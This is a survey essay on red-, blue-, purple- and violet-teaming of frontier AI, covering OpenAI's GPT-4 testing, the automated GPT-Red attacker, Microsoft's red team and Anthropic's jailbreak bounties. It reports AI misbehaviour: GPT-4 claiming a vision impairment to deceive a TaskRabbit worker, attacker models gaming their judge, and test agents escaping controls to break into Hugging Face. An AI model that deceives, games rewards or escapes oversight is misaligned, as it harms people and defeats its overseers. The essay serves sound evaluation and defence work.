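# Red, blue and combined teaming approaches to assessing frontier AI risk

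## What red, blue, purple and violet teams are

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The system can be a military plan, a bank's computer network or an AI model. A blue team defends the system by building protections, watching for attacks, and investigating and repairing faults. In purple teaming, the two teams work together, so that each attack the red team finds leads to a repair, and the red team then tries again. Violet teaming, the newest of these terms, means finding out how an AI system might harm an institution or a public good, then using the same system to help defend that institution or good.

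The terms now appear in discussions of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Red teaming is by far the best established. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe it as an emerging standard practice in industry, government and academia that regulations such as the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act now include. But the term changed meaning when it moved from computer security to AI, so a reader who knows the older meaning can easily misread a result about a chatbot.

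### From war games to computer networks

The colours come from Kriegsspiel ("wargame"), a tabletop game. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted it in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s.

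Red teaming also came to mean challenging an organization's own assumptions and plans, without breaking into anything. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up red teams to argue against prevailing assumptions, and the Army began to teach officers to do the same with their own side's plans. Majumdar and colleagues regard this kind of challenge as the core of red teaming, and they object that AI companies mostly test models they have already built, when a red team could have questioned the project at the start.

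In computer security, the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar specialists called "tiger teams". *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation. The blue team defends against the attack over a significant period and in realistic conditions, while a neutral white team referees. The entry also uses "blue team" more loosely for specialists who review a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team tests it.

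European financial regulators have developed the method furthest in public. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing banks and similar firms, each test begins with research into who would plausibly attack the firm, and how. Red team testers then use those methods on the firm's live systems. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the blue team does not, because the test is meant to show whether it notices the intruders and how it responds. The firm receives an account of its strengths and weaknesses rather than a pass or fail.

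Purple teaming mostly happens after the attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires the red team and the defenders to meet within ten weeks of the end of the attack. They review the weaknesses found, discuss what else the red team could have done and use the results in a repair plan. The two sides cooperate during the attack only as a last resort, for instance when the defenders keep catching the red team near the end of the test. In a variant called catch-and-release, the defenders report each detection to the red team. Once the red team confirms that the activity was its own, the defenders unblock the account or machine so that the test can continue. Because the defenders then know about the test, it gives less evidence of how they would respond to a real attack.

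### What changed when red teams turned to AI

Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, a US presidential executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The rest of the definition mentions adversarial methods and cooperation with developers, but not defenders.

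Much AI red teaming consists of writing prompts and judging the replies. For example, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, reports results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, gave forbidden answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%. These percentages don't measure how often attacks would succeed, since a prompt test of this kind gives security staff no chance to notice an intruder. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having experts judge whether what it produces is dangerous. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people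 who ask an AI model for security help are defenders.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in computer security, and shows a gap between the two traditions. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms with the host organisation beforehand, scanning its systems or exploiting its ordinary software. The security papers covered more stages of an attack, but none described attacking an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what company teams do in private, though reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain a gap this complete.

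Security and AI red teams also have different aims. A security red team can make its point by finding one way in, since that is all an intruder needs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teams as coverage, a view of every kind of harm a system might produce, and adds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. AI systems are also harder to repair. Programmers can often close a hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have made little progress against images doctored to fool AI classifiers, despite studying them for over a decade. Defenders of AI systems therefore often have to add layers of protection around a weakness they cannot remove.

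Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of security red teaming, with the same written rules of engagement and the same study of real attackers. Their opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that adopting the security model would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The case for merging seems strong for an AI system connected to a company's email and files, because an attacker will take whichever route is easiest. It is weaker where there is no attacker. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a chatbot that offers false legal information to ordinary users, who may then be fined for relying on it in court. A blue team watching for intruders would not detect this problem.

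"Blue team" is also used more loosely now. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) applies the term to a loop in which an AI agent tests another model, diagnoses its failures, retrains it and tests it again. In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol spent twelve hours trying to restore safe behaviour to a version of the open model Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had removed. The agent could measure its progress on 338 questions any number of times, but used a separate set of 337 only after committing to a final version. This work consists of review and repair, with no live attack to detect, which is close to NIST's looser sense of the term. Researchers also use "red team" and "blue team" when testing measures to contain AI models they do not trust.

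Aviv Ovadya proposed the term "violet teaming" in *Wired* in 2023. In *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation*, a talk at the US National Academies, Titus (2023) compared it with the older colours of teaming, describing those as "only about the technology". That description fits much prompt-based AI testing, but not the European bank tests, which cover staff and procedures as well as software. Usage of the term is not yet settled. Majumdar and colleagues describe violet teaming as a combination of the red team's search for risks with the blue team's solutions, which is hard to tell apart from purple teaming. Ovadya's version also requires that the system posing the threat help with the defence, and that the defence protect an institution or a public good.

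### What an exercise has to specify

Feffer and colleagues examined six public cases of AI red teaming, five at AI companies and one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that the term covered very different activities. People wrote and judged the attacks by hand in 20 of the papers, and did so with help from AI models in 42. Another 14 papers used algorithms that altered a prompt step by step until the attack succeeded, and 28 targeted a particular component, such as the training data or the handling of rare languages.

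The six cases varied just as much in effort. Two reportedly involved six or seven months of work before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. When such a team reports nothing about a harder subject, the most likely reason may be that nobody tested for it. In every case, red teaming still found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, though the findings never led the developer to withhold the model.

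To make exercises comparable, Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after their work. One question is which artefact the team attacked, including the version of the model, its stage of development and the safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. A bare model can behave very differently from a finished product with filters, so a result for one may be poor evidence about the other.

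Another question is the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to get into its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks would only make the smooth talker look suspicious, and a bank that equips its testers for the wrong crime may gain a false sense of security. The papers in the survey used different threat models, not always explicitly. Some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the model's training.

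A red team also needs to know in advance what counts as harmful and how much of it is acceptable, and people differ on both. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which reasonable people disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaks of private data. In 22 interviews with people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a practitioner's academic discipline influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The scoring is also uncertain. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools able to run tests used an AI model as judge, with no documentation of how reliable its judgments were.

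Last, someone has to act on the results. The question bank includes questions about who receives the report, who makes the repairs and how to check that they work. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which changed the product only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same weakness.

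### The links between a capability and a harm

Even a well-specified exercise usually tests only some of the steps between what a model can do and somebody getting hurt. Suppose a shop near a bank hires out power drills. An engineer can test whether a drill cuts through a steel vault door. An inspector can test whether the shop's staff turn away a customer who wants a drill for a burglary, including one who lies about it. A researcher could give drills to some would-be burglars and hand tools to others, and compare how far they get. None of these tests shows what happens once the alarm goes off and the police arrive, or once the bank hears about the drills and buys a thicker door. The burglar has to succeed at every step, and risk modellers sometimes assign a probability to each.

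A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI companies, recommends running it before the developer adds safeguards, using every tool that the threat model allows, including further training, to find an upper bound on what the model can do. If the model fails under these conditions and the testers tried hard enough, the later steps on that route to harm hardly matter.

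In a safeguard evaluation, which corresponds to the inspector in the shop, testers attack the finished model or product, mainly with prompts. The Frontier Model Forum advises repeating the test whenever the developer changes the training or the protections, or adds a new tool. Most of what people call AI red teaming is safeguard evaluation. It can show that a safeguard fails, but the failure doesn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. For example, Feffer and colleagues note that "how to build a bomb?" has become a default test question, although related information is on Wikipedia.

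An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers typically run a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another has, say, only web search. If 30 in 100 people completed the task with the model and 25 in 100 without it, the uplift would be five percentage points, even if the 30% success rate looked alarming by itself. If the trial used a model without safeguards, the result would show what someone who stole the model could gain from it, which may be more than an ordinary customer could.

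That leaves the response of defenders and institutions, and with it real-world impact, meaning the harm or benefit outside the test after everyone affected has reacted. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy covers tests before release and has no category for this. The European bank tests come closer, because real staff respond to an attack without knowing it is an exercise. But the attackers never deliberately do damage, and a firm is normally tested this way only once every three years.

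## OpenAI's red teams, from GPT-4 to automated attackers

In early 2022, OpenAI asked outside experts to test DALL-E 2, its image-generation model. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red teaming as mostly manual. Since then, OpenAI has written down a procedure for outside testers and trained AI models to attack other models.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

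OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training and seven months before its public release. More than 50 experts took part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its account of the model's risks and testing, their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* (2023), a Financial Times article. Those interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most were paid about $100 an hour. If the other testers worked similar hours, the whole exercise took about three months to a year of one person's full-time work.

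The experts worked with several versions of the model. GPT-4-early followed instructions but had few safeguards, while later versions had safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. The experts found the raw model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, too hard to steer towards the behaviour they wanted to study.

The testers studying weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. The comparison was an informal forerunner of an uplift study. Because the testers were experts who could tell a good answer from a bad one, the time they saved is a poor guide to what a novice would gain.

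OpenAI also reported that the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the red team, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent and, after connecting it to outside sources of information, to find somewhere to make it. Perhaps the accounts differ because OpenAI did not count an untested suggestion as engineering.

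In another chemistry test, a tester connected GPT-4 to search tools and had it find compounds for sale that were similar to a harmless leukaemia drug. The tester then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake, so the strength of this safeguard remained unclear. Few other parts of the exercise involved a safeguard outside the model.

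The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC judged the model ineffective overall at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. However, ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI accepted that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own further training, before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

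OpenAI used the findings to change the model. It added prompts from the red team to its training data, and a second copy of GPT-4 graded the model's answers against written rules, so that training rewarded proper refusals. The experts' work also helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build. Lauren Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's responses became considerably safer during the months of testing. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The red team's share of that improvement can't be determined, because the two models differed in many other ways.

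Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, still found stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions of the model, and it made up more names and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only tester from Africa. OpenAI acknowledged that most participants had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruiting favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It called the exercise "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". The weapons testers studied what the model could do but did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it for weapons. OpenAI also noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. One participant, Aviv Ovadya, drew the idea of violet teaming from the experience.

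### Turning findings into repeatable tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later described the company's general method. It divides a campaign into four steps, beginning with deciding what to test and who should test it. OpenAI's staff set the initial priorities because they have seen early results and know how the company built the model. For each area they ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" and use the answers to choose whom to invite. Testing GPT-4 required scientists and security specialists, while testing DALL-E 3 required people who understood misleading images and bias. The invited experts can then expand or refine the priorities.

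Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will receive. Testing a version without safeguards can reveal new abilities early, but the results may be out of date by the time of release. Testing a version with only some safeguards shows whether the model refuses harmful requests, but not how the finished product will behave. Only the released product has every safeguard, including monitoring and the suspension of abusive accounts, and by then the public is already using it. Testing in phases is one way to handle this trade-off. In the fourth phase described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, 65 people tested near-final versions by talking to them through the iPhone app, as a customer would.

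OpenAI then gives the testers instructions and access to the model. When the aim is to find unfamiliar risks, it leaves them free to explore. Otherwise it may specify the subjects and the threat model. Testers may use the ordinary product, a programming interface that lets them send many prompts automatically, or a tool that shows several answers side by side. They record each prompt and response, the type of problem, and how severe they rate it and why.

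The last step is to interpret the records. A response may break an existing policy, or no policy may cover it, in which case OpenAI has to decide what the model should have done. For example, after testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, OpenAI built safeguards and a test to detect departures from the approved voices. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave the testers' prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many similar ones. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten them. OpenAI can easily rerun a test like this whenever it changes the product.

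Ahmad and colleagues describe several limits of red teaming. Findings go out of date as products change, and the work takes a lot of time and money. Testers may suffer from prolonged exposure to disturbing material, and anyone who leaks a newly discovered attack may help the people the testing was meant to stop. Early access can also give some testers an advantage in research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The white paper also calls for "externally specified thresholds", under which someone other than the developer would decide how much risk is too much.

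### Training a model to attack

Automated red teaming reduces the cost. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. The developer trains the attacker through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Early attackers of this kind repeated themselves because, once they found a prompt that worked, they could keep getting the same reward for nearly identical prompts. Developers could instead ask a model that hadn't been trained as an attacker for a list of attacks, but these were varied and very few succeeded.

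Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem in two. First, a language model produces thousands of different goals, each with its own question for the judge. If the goal is to make the target urge daily exercise, the judge has to say whether the response does so. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts unlike its earlier ones. To measure likeness, software turns each prompt into a list of numbers and compares the lists:

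variety reward = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

In one version, the researchers removed the part of each list that represents the goal, to compare attacks by style and tactics. Otherwise, an attacker could look inventive by applying one trick to many subjects.

The full reward multiplies four scores, for success, closeness to a sample attack, variety and brevity, so a low score on any one of them takes away much of the total. Closeness counts only on the first attempt and variety only on later ones. The researchers added the brevity score after attackers learned to make their prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

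They tried the method on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 test goals and ten attempts at each. In the results below, higher variety scores are better.

| How the researchers produced the attacks | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting without attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success and brevity only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Separate goals and sample attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
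| The same, plus a reward for variety | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with variety judged by style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates overstate how often the attackers achieved their assigned goals, because an attack counted as successful whenever OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the response as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues measured success against those goals, the attackers trained for variety succeeded only 3% of the time. They had largely learned to trigger the filter and ignore their instructions. The researchers acknowledge that, more generally, rewarding an attacker for fooling the judge may teach it to find faults in the judge instead of the target. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

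The method did better in a second experiment, on indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. Success, as measured by the goal-specific judge alone, rose from 2% for the untrained attacker to 35% for the attacker rewarded for varied style.

### GPT-Red

Prompt injection became more important as companies gave AI agents access to email, files and websites. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

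OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models improve together. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack succeeds. The defenders earn one when they resist the attack and complete the user's original task, so refusing everything earns them nothing. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Each training scenario has a threat model that specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file.

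OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios not used in its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

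OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3. One type of attack discovered in the process worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model at the time. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked whether the model had become safer just by doing less, and found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

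This is close to purple teaming, except that a model replaces the human attackers and training replaces the repair team. The 0.05% figure comes from scenarios held back from training, which makes it stronger evidence than a score on familiar exercises. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, and an attacker using different methods might do better. Resistance to planted instructions also doesn't prevent every kind of failure. In July 2026, the month OpenAI announced GPT-Red, agents in its own cybersecurity tests escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

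### Microsoft's distinction between red teaming and benchmarking

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that have already been defined. A red team can also look for new harms, including those that arise only in the setting where a particular product is used.

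Microsoft's red team tested whether a persuasive language model could run a telephone scam by connecting one to speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools. The resulting system could hold a scam conversation with no human caller. In another operation, testers posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. Microsoft is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. The team also tested a video-processing service and found an outdated software component that could give an intruder access to internal resources. A benchmark of harmful prompts would have missed this weakness because it was not in the AI model.

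By this definition, OpenAI's last step turns red teaming into benchmarking. This is a sensible use of the findings because a repeatable test can show whether an old fault has returned. But a model that passes every such test has only avoided the failures that earlier testers found, so people still have to look for others.

Microsoft also uses automation, through a free toolkit called PyRIT that generates attacks and scores responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues find AI judges good enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team uses human experts in those fields. They also advise trying simple attacks first, because real attackers usually do.

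Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and product teams fix them. Microsoft repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 language models. The team aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and doesn't expect any number of rounds to make a system completely secure. By that standard, the cost of each further attempt matters as much as the model's failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring that cuts off an account after a few attempts could therefore help more than further improving the model.

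### Can a developer test itself?

A developer that chooses its own testers can pick lenient ones, exclude the most worrying subject from the scope, or leave too little time to study it. A company in a hurry to release a product may do any of these without intending to mislead anyone.

Some evidence supports each concern. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities for testing, and ARC never received the final GPT-4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, which evaluates frontier models, had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model. METR also warned that testing models before release is not enough to manage their risks. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

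In its defence, OpenAI points out that it asks outside laboratories to apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Access has also improved since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates, and that it had worked with METR, two other private organisations and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that the two companies also tested each other's models in 2025. A rival has little reason to be lenient, though both companies benefit if the public trusts the industry. Anthropic has also invited the public to attack its safeguards.

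The dispute sharpened after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI then published principles that give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them and allow developers to request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors and set out procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

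Critics found the access much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

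Testing models on a schedule that isn't tied to release dates would ease the time pressure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of product release dates. METR still needed the developers' approval to disclose non-public information.

When testers report a serious failure, the developer's influence hardly weakens the evidence, because other people can often reproduce the failure and the developer had no reason to invent it. But when they find nothing wrong, the result is reliable only to the extent that they were free to look for problems. Developer-run red teaming is therefore much better at finding faults to repair than at showing that a model is safe. OpenAI itself now asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can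 evaluate frontier models before release.

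## Anthropic's misuse classifiers and the public attempts to break them

Since 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. OpenAI's testers searched GPT-4 for problems of any kind, whereas Anthropic gave its attackers a fixed list of questions and a rule for success. That makes a failed attack more informative, though only about those questions and attackers.

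### How the filters work

The filters are meant to block jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. In the paper's illustrative model, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. Real steps are not independent and an attacker can ask again, so the calculation explains the focus on universal jailbreaks but does not estimate risk.

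Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are needed because a filter trained only on forbidden examples might flag anything about chemistry.

A version of Claude without safety training then writes questions and answers that fit the rules. Software translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors, then train two classifiers on the whole collection. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. After Claude writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be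 harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

### The prize programme

Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and a survey to estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

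Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of what that model's answers typically scored. For most of the programme, Anthropic told participants which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get, and let them try once more.

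None of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grader's scoring rather than the filters, so some high scores probably overstate what they obtained. One report seemed to be a complete success until Anthropic found that, as at Microsoft, the weakness was in the surrounding software, which had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it.

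The researchers also replayed a sample of the attacks against different combinations of defences. Claude with its ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them, compared with 16% for a version without it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

The prototype that achieved these results also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so the company could not have released it.

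### Harmful help given and legitimate help refused

A filter can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = harmful exchanges allowed ÷ all harmful exchanges

false refusal rate = legitimate exchanges refused ÷ all legitimate exchanges

A blue team could get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by blocking nothing, but either filter would be useless. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses and increases false refusals.

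Harmful requests are rare, so a filter with even a low false refusal rate can block far more legitimate conversations than harmful ones. If 100 in every million conversations include a request for help with a weapon, a filter with a 5% miss rate would stop 95 of them. If it wrongly refused 0.38% of the other conversations, it would block about 3,800 legitimate ones. At 44%, it would block about 440,000.

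Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals for their updated filters, then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. They also used a smaller model, gave it many more examples of permitted content and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the filters reduced the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

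False refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on average, so students and working chemists probably encounter most of them. The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a person can study a refusal and try something else.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude that had filters meant to block content about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

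Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. All of them passed the first of eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

The prototype had lasted two months, but a filter that was practical for the company to run failed within a week. The higher thresholds may partly explain this, but the subject, questions and participants also differed. Anthropic says its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who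 kept triggering them and retrained the filters once it discovered a successful attack.

### What later versions changed

The original filters examined the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers learned to elicit answers that looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attack better but cost 50% more to run.

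To save money, they then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one. Since the cheap classifier refuses nothing by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final version, a probe does the first check. This is a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combined two scores:

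final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

For each version, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk breaks, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version of the filters | Computing cost relative to the original design | High-risk breaks | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
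|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to verify, but the gain in security is less certain. The tests produced too few breaks to show which version is stronger (one in 198,000 attempts and five in 569,000), and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version.

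But some attackers are stronger than the people in a bounty programme. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, US and UK government red teams also found a range of vulnerabilities in successive versions, before and after release.

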